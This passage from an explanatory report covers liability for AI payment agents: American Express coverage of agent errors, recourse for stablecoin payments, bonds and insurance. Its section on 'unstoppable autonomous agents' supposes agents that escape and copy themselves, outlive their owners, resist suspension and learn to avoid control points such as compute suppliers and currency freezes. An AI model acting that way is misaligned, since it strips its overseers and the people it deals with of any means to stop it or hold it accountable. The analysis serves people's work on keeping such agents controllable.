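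American Express plans to cover charges caused by an AI agent's error, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it proof of what the customer asked for, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Protection may not apply if the request was subjective, such as an instruction to buy the "best" item. In October 2026 the company published a system for capturing customers' requests, but it had no live integrations yet.

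When the cooperative's agent pays in stablecoins, no one automatically offers similar protection, because there is no card issuer to absorb the loss. The cooperative can arrange a refund promise from the firm, a bond or an insurance policy, all of which are easier to enforce if the agent's instructions are specific. For example, "Pay supplier A at most 90 for hourly temperatures" leaves much less room for dispute than "find us good weather data".

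### Agents that nobody can stop or sue

Except for a bond held in advance, all these forms of recourse work only if there is a person or company to pursue. Allen and colleagues worry about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which have wallets and other tools and which nobody can suspend or shut down. A developer might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself. If such an agent causes a loss and no human directs its transactions, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

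Existing law offers only partial help. According to Allen and colleagues, American money transmission rules regulate businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency, but not people who merely use it. Prosecutors in the case against a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, have argued that keeping such a service running amounts to operating a regulated business. That argument requires an operator, who is harder to identify when an agent creates and runs its own services.

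*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that outlive their owners. Responsibility for such an agent may be spread among the model's provider, the maker of the protected hardware, the network that rents out the computers and the agent's token holders, with none of them able to see inside it or stop it. The paper mentions Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents have their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. It also cites The DAO, a smart contract that had to be halted in 2016 through a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

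However, "unstoppable" is a matter of degree. An agent has to buy computing power, and suppliers can refuse to sell it. Circle can freeze the agent's USDC. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats the services that convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money as control points, but warns that an agent may learn to avoid them. An agent with several suppliers and money that no company can freeze would be much harder to stop than the cooperative's agent.

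The cooperative should keep the power to stop payments and withdraw its own money, even if protected hardware keeps the agent's key away from the firm. A stranger dealing with an agent that has no identifiable owner can't rely on anyone having that power. The stranger can ask to be paid before doing any work, or demand a bond, held in a contract, that a neutral party can award to a victim. The bond can provide compensation without a lawsuit, but it deters misconduct only if whoever or whatever controls the agent cares about losing the money.
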